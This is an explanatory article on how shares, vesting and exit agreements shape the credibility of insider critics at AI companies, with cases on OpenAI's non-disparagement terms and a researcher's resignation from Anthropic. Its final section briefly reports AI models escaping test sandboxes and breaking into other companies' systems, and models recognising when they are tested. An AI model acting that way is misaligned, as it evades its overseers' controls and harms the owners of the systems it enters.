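# Former employees turned critics of technology firms: how money affects the credibility and timing of their warnings

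## How shares, vesting and exit agreements work

Insider critics are current or former employees who publicly criticise the firm they work or worked for. In the technology industry, they have usually taken a large part of their pay in shares, so a person may earn a fortune at a company, or come within months of earning one, then leave and say that the company is dangerous. The fortune, or the wait for it, may affect whether people believe the warning. Some see a critic with nothing left to gain, while others ask why the warning came only once the shares had paid out. In a recent case, Jacob Coxon left the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. About ten weeks later, Anthropic listed on the stock market, and nearly all its staff became millionaires on paper. Judging such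 a case requires knowing what the person owned on the day they left, what they could sell, and what they had signed.

### Pay in shares

Startup employees often accept less cash in exchange for stock that might become very valuable, as Axios explained in *Silicon Valley's startup gamble faces employee scrutiny*. One form is the option, a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share's value on the day the option is granted. An option to buy at $3 is worth $47 if the share rises to $50, and nothing if the share falls below $3. Options can end up worthless even when the sale of a company looks like a success. When Amazon bought the router maker Eero for nearly $100 million, the deal reportedly valued Eero's stock at $0.03 a share, while employees would typically have paid about $3 to exercise an option.

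A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share later, free of charge, so it keeps some value as long as the share does. Private firms often add a condition that the company must first go public or be sold. Founders tend to hold restricted stock rather than units. They buy their shares for very little at the start, and the company keeps a right to take them back that covers fewer shares with each month of work. Profit units, which are rarer, give the holder a claim on a firm's future profits or growth. OpenAI, whose commercial arm was not an ordinary corporation until 2025, paid its staff in them for years.

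Almost all of these awards vest, meaning that employees own them only after working for a set period, usually four years in Silicon Valley. The first portion normally vests at twelve months, a date called the vesting cliff, and an employee who leaves before then gets nothing. Firms also make new grants over time, each with its own vesting schedule, so valued employees nearly always have unvested awards that they would lose by leaving.

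Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, because they have no open market and most firms restrict private sales. Holders mainly sell through tender offers, organised sales in which the firm, or an investor it has invited, sets the date, the price and the amount each person may sell. A stock market listing eventually ends this dependence on the firm, but usually only after a lock-up, a period during which insiders may not sell. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) gives several months as the traditional length of a lock-up.

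### One employee, four years

Ines, an invented engineer, joins a private AI firm with a grant of 48,000 shares that vest over 48 months. The first 12,000 vest together at month 12, known as the cliff, and 1,000 vest each month after that. For simplicity, the example assumes that the share price stays at $100 and there is no tax. The full grant is worth $4.8 million, and each month of work after the cliff adds $100,000 in vested shares.

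| Ines leaves at | She keeps | She loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Month 5 | Nothing | 48,000 shares ($4.8 million) |
| Month 13 | 13,000 shares ($1.3 million) | 35,000 shares ($3.5 million) |
| Month 49 | 48,000 shares ($4.8 million) | Nothing from this grant |

At month 5 she has earned no shares, but staying seven more months would bring her $1.2 million. If she resigns over a danger then, she gives up that money by not waiting. If she resigns at month 13, she still gives up most of the grant, but a sceptic will notice that she has just collected the first slice. By month 49 she forfeits no shares by leaving, unless she has had later grants.

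The table also shows how much she loses if the firm dismisses her for speaking out while still employed. If she waits until she has left, she loses nothing more under the vesting schedule, because her unvested shares are already gone and the vested ones are hers. But while the firm stays private, she can turn her $1.3 million or $4.8 million in shares into cash mainly through a tender offer, and the firm decides whom to invite. This gives her a reason to stay on good terms with the firm even if she has signed nothing.

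Options would make leaving even harder. If Ines held options with an exercise price of $10 and left at month 13, she would need $130,000 to buy her 13,000 shares, often within 90 days of her last day. She might also owe tax on a paper gain of $1.17 million, even though she could not sell the shares.

Suppose Ines leaves at month 49 and the firm then lists, still at $100 a share, on terms like Anthropic's. Anthropic's staff, other than the founders, could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and a further 35% is due for release once the company has reported its 2026 results, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). On those terms Ines could sell $480,000 of shares at once, $1.68 million some months later, and the remaining $2.64 million after that. Once the lock-up ends, the firm can no longer stop her selling. But criticising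 the firm can now cost her money in a new way, by lowering the share price. If she sells her first 10% and then publishes a warning that takes 5% off the price, she loses $216,000 on her remaining shares. Selling everything first would avoid that loss, but if the warning rests on important facts that investors do not know, the sale may amount to insider trading.

### The contracts that govern speech

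Nearly every technology employee signs a confidentiality agreement when hired, and it still applies after they leave. Under hers, Ines can say that she thinks the firm is reckless, but she cannot publish the internal test results that led her to think so. This weakens her warning, because outsiders would find the results far more persuasive than her opinion.

A non-disparagement clause forbids negative statements about the firm, even if they are true or rest wholly on public facts. Firms usually put it in the papers that employees sign when they leave, alongside a general release, in which employees give up the right to sue over anything that happened before signing. In return, the firm pays severance.

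Suppose the firm offers Ines $100,000 at month 13 for a release and a promise of silence. If she refuses, she loses the $100,000 and keeps her 13,000 shares. If she signs and then speaks, the firm can try to recover the money and sue for damages. Those are ordinary stakes, but refusing costs her $1.4 million in cash and shares if her share agreement lets the firm cancel vested shares when a leaver will not sign. OpenAI's exit papers contained a threat of this kind until 2024.

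Some agreements also forbid the signer to reveal that the agreement exists. An outsider weighing a lone critic against ten silent former colleagues therefore cannot tell how many of the ten took money to stay quiet.

### Critics and protected whistleblowers

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to an authority, the press or the public. An insider can also criticize a lawful project as a terrible idea without being a whistleblower. Whistleblowing does not automatically bring legal protection. In the United States, protection depends on what the person reports and through which channel.

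The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from punishing employees who report securities fraud and certain related offences to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It does not mention newspapers, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) a federal appeals court refused to protect two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed for talking to one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, and offers them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in cases above $1 million. The SEC also forbids firms, including private ones, to use confidentiality or severance terms to stop anyone from reporting to it. So Ines could sign the promise of silence and still lawfully take evidence of fraud to the SEC.

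Laws about fraud are a poor fit for a warning that AI may end in catastrophe. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is a better fit because it protects employees who work on managing safety risks at large AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the firm. It does not cover a resignation letter posted on social media. Anthropic's listing brought its staff under Sarbanes-Oxley, so an employee who reported that the company had misled investors about safety might now have a claim to protection. OpenAI is still private, so its staff would generally have to rely on other laws.

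### The sums at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Trading began on 19 November at an offer price of $83 a share. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, as Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*.

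OpenAI made its own confidential IPO filing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but has not gone public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The new target is 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026).

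*Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the most transparent estimate of staff wealth at Anthropic. The prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. At $83 each, they come to $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Exercising the options would cost about $5 billion at the average price of $2.91 that Cameron gives, and tax will take far more. Totals of this kind normally include unvested awards, which employees forfeit when they leave, but they leave out shares that employees already own.

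Holdings also varied widely around the average. IANS reported that about 5,100 employees, 96% of the workforce, held more than $1 million, and some 2,800 held more than $10 million. Estimates of the number holding more than $100 million range from at least 400 (Fore) to 600 (Cameron).

Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, put the staff's gains at $430 billion, a figure that may well include the seven founders. The pool of options and units was worth about $272 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, and adding the founders, at somewhat over $20 billion each, brings the total close to $430 billion.

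This wealth is still in shares rather than cash. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the second day at $88.30, which cut the value of the employee pool by some $65 billion. Current and former staff, together with directors, officers and consultants other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Nobody outside the company knows how many they sold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes a cap of 10% of that group's locked-up holdings, so they cannot sell most of their shares until 2027.

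OpenAI's staff have had to rely on tender offers to sell their shares. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界, lists sales of $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 at a company valuation of $500 billion, and about $7 billion in a deal reported in August 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In the last of these, OpenAI itself bought the shares from current and former employees. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion by mid-June, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

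In a share sale earlier in 2026, Anthropic employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of stock that investors had reportedly offered to buy. 金融界 suggests that some held on to their shares because they expected a better price after the listing. Waiting for a higher price may also delay resignations. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many would now leave.

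### Where a critic's money stands

A critic may have given money up, may still hold shares, may have sold them, or may earn money from the criticism.

Listeners are most impressed by critics who gave up money. Ines at month 5 has forgone $4.8 million, so her warning is a statement against interest, which people tend to believe more readily because it cost the speaker something. But the figure is uncertain because it assumes that she would have stayed for four years, that the firm would have kept her, and that the shares would have held their price. It also leaves out whatever she kept.

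A critic who still holds shares could lose money if the public believes her warning. Holding them is therefore some evidence of sincerity, though the same shares could have led her to soften or delay the warning. Researchers have used corporate fraud cases to test whether shares deter reporting. She may also have no choice about holding the shares if a lock-up prevents her from selling. Her exposure can also be smaller than it seems. Advisers to staff at AI firms say many of their clients use variable prepaid forwards, contracts that pay cash now in exchange for shares due later (*AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees*, The News International, 2026). Someone with such a contract still owns the shares but has passed on much of the risk that their price will fall.

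A critic who has sold her shares no longer loses money if the price falls, but she can be accused of objecting only after she had taken the money. The sale alone is poor evidence for that accusation, because many employees with no complaint against their firm also sell. One adviser in the same article said that technology clients worried most about having their wealth concentrated in a single company's stock.

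Criticising a former employer can bring in a book advance, speaking fees, donations to a new organisation, investment in a rival venture, or an award from the SEC. This money gives critics an incentive to speak, and perhaps to exaggerate. The order of events matters, because a publisher's offer that arrives a year after the warning probably didn't prompt it unless the critic expected the offer.

One person can be in all four positions within a few months. Suppose Ines resigns at month 25, just before the listing, with 25,000 shares vested. She forfeits 23,000 unvested shares, worth $2.3 million. On the first trading day she sells 2,500 shares for $250,000 and keeps 22,500, worth $2.25 million. A publisher then pays her $200,000 for a book about the firm. Her supporters can truthfully say that she gave up $2.3 million, and her former employer can truthfully say that she kept shares worth $2.5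 million and got a book deal.

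## Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024, and refused to sign the company's exit papers. He expected to lose shares he had already earned, which made up most of his family's wealth. He wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, although he had no exposé ready to publish. His refusal also helped make public the exit terms that had kept other former staff quiet for years.

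### How OpenAI's terms worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in profit units, which they could sell only in tender offers that the company ran. The onboarding papers for new recruits included a line requiring anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including the vested ones. Hardly anyone gave the line much thought, and even a careful reader would have expected to give up only the right to sue.

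Employees saw the release only when they left. It waived claims, but it also forbade them to disparage OpenAI for life. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses. Signers promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", and not to interfere with the company's relations with its staff, suppliers and investors. If they broke these promises, they were liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". The agreement itself was also secret, so they could not admit to having signed it.

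A firm normally buys this kind of silence with severance, like the $100,000 offered to Ines. OpenAI offered leavers only what they already had.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to decide quickly. Vox, a news site that obtained hundreds of pages of company documents, found two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days, although the onboarding papers allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another, who wanted two more weeks, received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. One man hired a lawyer and declined. OpenAI then threatened to exclude him from future tender offers instead of cancelling his units, which would have left him owning units he had no way to sell.

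The incorporation papers of the company that held the staff's units supported both threats. They let OpenAI cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who could take part in a tender offer. On one reading, the onboarding papers required only a general release, not OpenAI's own version, so a departing employee might have been able to submit a short waiver drafted by their own lawyer, though someone with seven days and no lawyer was unlikely to think of that.

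### What Kokotajlo expected to lose

Kokotajlo explained his decision in a statement of 4 June 2024, which *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reprinted in full. The paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had made clear to him that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days if he did not sign the exit agreement. He and his wife decided, after much thought, that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy unethical, and the company accepted this. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

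When readers on LessWrong asked how much he had given up, Kokotajlo said it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME put the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, he expected the refusal to leave his family with about $350,000 instead of $2.35 million.

Kokotajlo kept the units in the end, as he confirmed in May 2024 after the press had covered the story. They have probably risen considerably in value since. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion when he left and at $852 billion in the August 2026 share purchase, though new share issues will have diluted his stake.

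So his stand may have cost him nothing, apart from the unvested units that any leaver forfeits. The sum he was prepared to give up still shows outsiders how strongly he held his beliefs when he made the choice, whatever happened later. Similarly, a gambler who bets his savings on a horse has shown how confident he was, even if the track cancels the race and returns his money.

The expected loss Kokotajlo accepted depends on how likely he thought he was to lose the equity. If he put the chance at 90%, his expected loss was $1.8 million. If he thought the threat was a bluff and put it at 10%, it was $200,000. The higher figure fits the evidence much better. OpenAI had made the threat in writing, there was no public example of anyone defying it and keeping their units, and he described the equity as gone before he had any sign of getting it back. Some readers proposed raising money to compensate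 him, but only after he had refused to sign.

The units' $2 million value was uncertain. OpenAI capped the profits they could earn, controlled when holders could sell, and claimed a right to buy the units back at "fair market value". A cautious person might have valued them well below the price in the last tender offer. Even at half that price, the units would have been most of what the family owned.

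The sacrifice is good evidence that Kokotajlo sincerely distrusted OpenAI, but it does not support any particular allegation, because he had not yet made one. He wrote at the time that he was not sure what he would want to say.

### Exposure and retreat

The terms became public on 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) described the release and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign it. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources said this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked the company whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

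Sam Altman posted an apology the next day. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never clawed any back, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. The claim about clawbacks may well be true, but it is not very reassuring, because a company never has to carry out a threat when nearly everyone gives in to it.

On 22 May Vox published signed company documents that cast doubt on Altman's claim of ignorance. Altman alone had signed the incorporation papers, in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, but exit papers dated 29 April 2024 still contained the restrictive terms.

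Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman did know. His signature does not quite prove that, since chief executives sign many papers that lawyers drafted and they have barely read. But a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and somebody had to decide to include that threat. It is harder to believe that Kwon didn't know, because the letter he signed was short and clear.

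OpenAI then gave way on most points. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, promised never to take vested equity, and said it was releasing former employees from their earlier non-disparagement promises unless the promise was mutual. The emails it sent them differed. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017 and held no equity, got a message releasing him outright. William Saunders, a later employee, quoted one saying only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which leaves the company room to change its mind. Schlatter also noticed that he was now free to criticise OpenAI but not to mention that he had ever been under an agreement, and he had to write to the human resources department for permission to do so.

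This made it hard for outsiders to tell who could speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted more than 500 people who might have signed and only five who had publicly reported a release. It suggested that OpenAI had left some people out. In the comments, the reporter who had broken the story disagreed. About half a dozen former staff she had interviewed before the releases had all since told her they were free. She had heard from nobody still bound except people with mutual agreements, a group that probably included the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. Her sample was small, but an aggrieved signer was more likely to contact her than anyone else.

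OpenAI's promise about vested equity left open who could sell it. The company told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change. But according to CNBC's reporting, which thezvi quotes, in at least two tender offers OpenAI had let current staff sell up to $10 million and former staff only $2 million. Kokotajlo's whole holding was just small enough to sell within the $2 million limit, while an early employee who left with $20 million in equity might have needed ten such sales. Later in June 2024 OpenAI told shareholders that current and former staff would have the same limit, but it still decides when a sale takes place and who may take part.

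Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It began removing them on 1 June. He said that Anthropic would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns, and regretted that some had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022, replied that his own agreement, from which the company had since released him, had clearly barred him from revealing that it existed.

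### The "right to warn" letter

On the day of Kokotajlo's statement, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to tell anyone. They considered whistleblower laws insufficient because those laws mostly concern illegal acts, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

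They asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This wording covers a blocked sale as well as a cancelled unit.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
- Companies would support open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets.
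- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Casey Newton objected that the signatories had offered very little detail. Kokotajlo made one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said staff thought that Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before anyone had tested it properly. The company denied this. Newton thought that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general alarm to actual products and decisions, though he accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain why.

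Later in June, after Newton wrote, Microsoft withdrew its denial of the one specific complaint and acknowledged that it had tested the model in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Newton's broader objection still has some force. The critics may have given so few details because of confidentiality or because they had none to give, and readers could not tell which.

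The objection matters less if the letter is read as a request for rules, which is how some signatories clearly meant it. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, said there was nothing he currently wanted to warn about at either his present or former employer. He signed because he thought any laboratory building such powerful systems should let its staff speak.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the fourth principle because he thought it would let safety staff publish secrets on their own judgement, including some that could be dangerous. He also feared that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. He argued that laboratory staff had always been free to voice worries about AI risk in public, as long as they kept confidences. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues asked for her ethical concerns before a launch, knowing that she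 might delay it, because they trusted her to be reasonable. thezvi supported the first three principles but thought that the fourth went too far, and that someone who sees a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences.

Achiam's point about secrets is serious, but his account of a free debate is hard to reconcile with the exit papers. OpenAI's former staff had signed away the right to criticise the company, even if its current staff were free to discuss the end of the world.

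### What former staff said once released

The releases were a rough test of whether the clause had kept former employees from making serious accusations. If it had, some of those accusations should have appeared once the clause was gone.

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of certain company practices. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor, so his account calls for some caution. Two watchdog groups later drew on insider accounts for a collection called "The OpenAI Files", which, according to Nolan (2025),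 raised concerns about the company's governance, leadership and safety culture.

Most of the former staff's criticism was about trust and priorities. They did not reveal a series of hidden accidents or dangerous test results, and much of the anger in the first weeks was about the exit agreements themselves. A sceptic could conclude that the non-disparagement clause had suppressed very little.

Beth Barnes signed the release when she left OpenAI and went on to lead METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Her account best explains why the test is weak. As far as she could recall, fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. She had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest, and it had not occurred to her that the company could claw it back. She did think that she and many other researchers had held back criticism, but she gave stronger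 reasons for it. Confidentiality agreements already covered anything they had seen inside, laboratories could make life harder for a critic's friends and collaborators, and many researchers preferred to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

If Barnes is right, the non-disparagement clause added restrictions only on opinions and on criticism based on public facts. OpenAI lifted that clause but left the confidentiality agreements in place, so the documents and test results that would have satisfied Newton stayed secret. The silence after May 2024 is therefore weak evidence of whether there was more to tell. Other people had ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. One former employee who still had a financial interest in OpenAI commented that most people do not want to be associated with a controversy and have little desire to attack an old employer.

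The clause also made silence misleading. Some former OpenAI staff had moved into AI policy or safety testing, including in government, and outsiders could easily take their silence as approval of the company.

### Laws protecting AI whistleblowers

OpenAI withdrew the terms of its exit agreements because of bad publicity and pressure from its own staff, before any court had ruled on them. Lawmakers have since given AI employees some protection, though little of it would have helped Kokotajlo.

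California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to what the letter's signatories wanted, because it covers dangers that may be legal. It protects safety staff who report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company may not use a contract to prevent these reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the person who reported monthly updates on their response.

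Under California's SB 53, an agreement like OpenAI's could not now lawfully keep an employee with a safety job covered by the law from going to the state attorney general. But most staff at an AI company do not have such jobs, and someone who resigns and then says publicly that the company cannot be trusted with powerful AI has little protection beyond ordinary free speech and contract law.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would reach further than California's SB 53, covering contractors as well as employees across the whole industry. It would protect them when they reported a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and could not sign these rights away. Like SB 53, the bill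 protects reports to the authorities, to Congress or within the company, but not to the press. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It goes further than the American measures in two ways that would matter to someone like Kokotajlo. It protects people who learned of a breach in a job they have since left, and it can protect them when they go public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. Employers cannot make them waive these rights. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so a general warning that a company is reckless would not qualify. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an engineer who works in San Francisco for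 an American company, even if that company sells its models in Europe.

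## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before he had earned any shares, whereas Kokotajlo expected to lose shares he had already earned. Coxon was 27 and worked on pre-training, the stage in which an AI model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic about four months before he resigned.

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By self-improving, he meant AI that does the research to build its own successors, perhaps faster than people can check it.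 Two days later, the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

More senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, as another Fortune article (2026) noted. The article attributed the different response this time to the post's reach and a more receptive political climate. Coxon's finances can't explain the early attention, because the post already had 115 million views when Axios first reported on his shares.

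### The shares he lost and the shares he kept

Mills (2026) reported that news in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Coxon told her that Anthropic's staff must work for six months before any stock vests, and he had left after four. He still owned equity in OpenAI. The article did not give the value of either holding.

The headline claims more than the article supports. Coxon gave up the chance to earn Anthropic shares, as does anyone who resigns with unvested stock, whatever the reason. "His equity" also suggests that he left with nothing, but he still had shares from more than two years at OpenAI. "Whistleblower" suggests that he had exposed wrongdoing, which he hadn't. Someone who saw only the headline could easily think his case was like Kokotajlo's.

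Still, Coxon could have received a large sum by waiting only two more months. If his grant was to vest evenly over four years, an eighth of it would have vested at the six-month cliff. On a hypothetical grant of $4 million, staying until early November would have brought him $500,000. He could also have expected to sell some of it fairly soon. When he resigned, Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. It listed on 19 November, within weeks of when his first shares would have vested.

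The average of $43.9 million in awards for each Anthropic employee does not show how much Coxon lost by resigning. It includes options to buy shares at a few dollars each, which the company is very unlikely to have granted to new employees in the spring of 2026. Long-serving staff had also benefited from years of growth in the share price, compared with four months for Coxon.

Coxon may well have lost more by leaving the industry than by giving up his Anthropic grant. A young researcher who has trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic could expect many more years of very high pay, and a rival would probably have offered him new shares. That loss would end if he returned to the industry, but he has lost the grant permanently.

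### "Nothing to gain"

Some sceptics regard warnings about deadly AI as a way of promoting it, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). Coxon brought up his finances to answer that suspicion. His post said, "This is not a marketing stunt," and he then told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* was rude about him in its headline but repeated the point without disputing it.

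The argument works for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, because Coxon owns a stake in OpenAI, and if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, it presumably raises OpenAI's value too. His stake could be valuable, since a grant from 2023 would have grown enormously with the company's valuation. But he may have sold much of it in the October 2025 tender offer, when he was probably still on the staff.

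Coxon's OpenAI shares give him a possible motive to praise the company, but he has behaved like someone who doesn't much care about their price. He accused OpenAI by name and was harsher about its staff than about Anthropic's, even though OpenAI still has a large say in when he can sell. He now campaigns for governments to limit the training of AI models to 5% of AI computing power, with an international body monitoring the chips. That rule would hurt OpenAI's shareholders.

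Coxon also criticized OpenAI, which weakens the opposite theory a cynic might offer, that as an OpenAI shareholder he was attacking OpenAI's main rival just before its listing.

### The conversation at Stanford

Coxon himself suspected others of having financial motives. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) describes his conversation with Rob Reich, a Stanford University political scientist, before about 200 people at the university on 9 November. Coxon said that AI companies, "as financial entities", want to go as fast as possible, and that they pay "lip service" to slowing down only so that worried employees don't leave en masse. He blamed President Trump's light regulation of AI partly on two of his advisers, the Nvidia chief Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks. He said they "only say things that benefit their stock price".

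Coxon passes this test, since acting on what he says would lower the value of the shares he is known to own. But the test is crude, because Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips and could still be right about regulation.

If Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, his first shares would have vested around the time of the Stanford event. By then he was wondering how much his resignation had achieved. "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind," he said. He thought protest aimed at companies was less effective than national political campaigning, which he also found "kind of cringe". He agreed with Reich that, ideally, a benevolent technocrat would sort everything out.

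Coxon told technically minded students that they had about a year to contribute at laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic before self-improving AI took over and only politics was left. Two months earlier, he had called on staff at those companies to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two statements can be reconciled if he wants the students to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, which he called the most pressing scientific field. His own job had been to make the models more capable, so he could quit it and still encourage others to do safety research. That position would weaken any idea that decent people must stay out of the laboratories.

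### What he saw and what he predicted

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because he thought competition would force companies to "cut corners" and supervise their models less thoroughly. This is in some tension with the claim in his post that "neither company is acting responsibly".

He seems to consider the race itself irresponsible, however carefully a company runs it, which would make the two statements consistent. The Next Web explained that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. His argument is about the position both companies are in, and someone who had never worked at either could make it.

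Coxon's inside information is mostly about attitudes. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that no rival would be as careful. He told Mills that the paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and helped people justify pressing on. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. At Stanford he added that people in AI safety circles had privately discussed whether a coup led by Anthropic against the American government would benefit the world. His listeners had only his word for this, and he was describing private discussion rather than a plan.

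Coxon's sincerity matters most for claims like these, which outsiders can't easily check. The lost grant is a modest reason to think he described his colleagues honestly. But he avoided owning Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, which is not long to get to know a company of more than 5,000 people. Someone who had worked there for five years would have seen far more, but would almost certainly be rich from it.

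Two researchers who had left AI companies in February 2026 gave different kinds of testimony, and both drew far smaller audiences than Coxon. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, as writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He was speaking from experience but gave no reason for leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users. Her complaint was narrower than Coxon's and much easier to follow up, since outsiders can see what advertising the company introduces.

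Coxon's forecast is a separate matter from his testimony. In an interview that The Bhutanese republished, he called AI escaping human control "the default trajectory in the next couple of years", unless people act. Giving up a grant shows that he takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't make him better at predicting AI. The evidence he relied on was also largely public.

Much of that evidence came from one summer. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Coxon said incidents like this one helped spur him to speak, according to Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet.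 It first described these incidents mainly as operational failures. After finding a fourth case in September, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that these had generally been security incidents. He wouldn't predict the future, and he accepted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. But if the immediate danger is software accessing systems it shouldn't, he thought better security might be the more attainable place to start. Coxon and Dinaburg drew different conclusions from the same break-ins about what comes next, and they would still disagree if Coxon had forfeited far more money.

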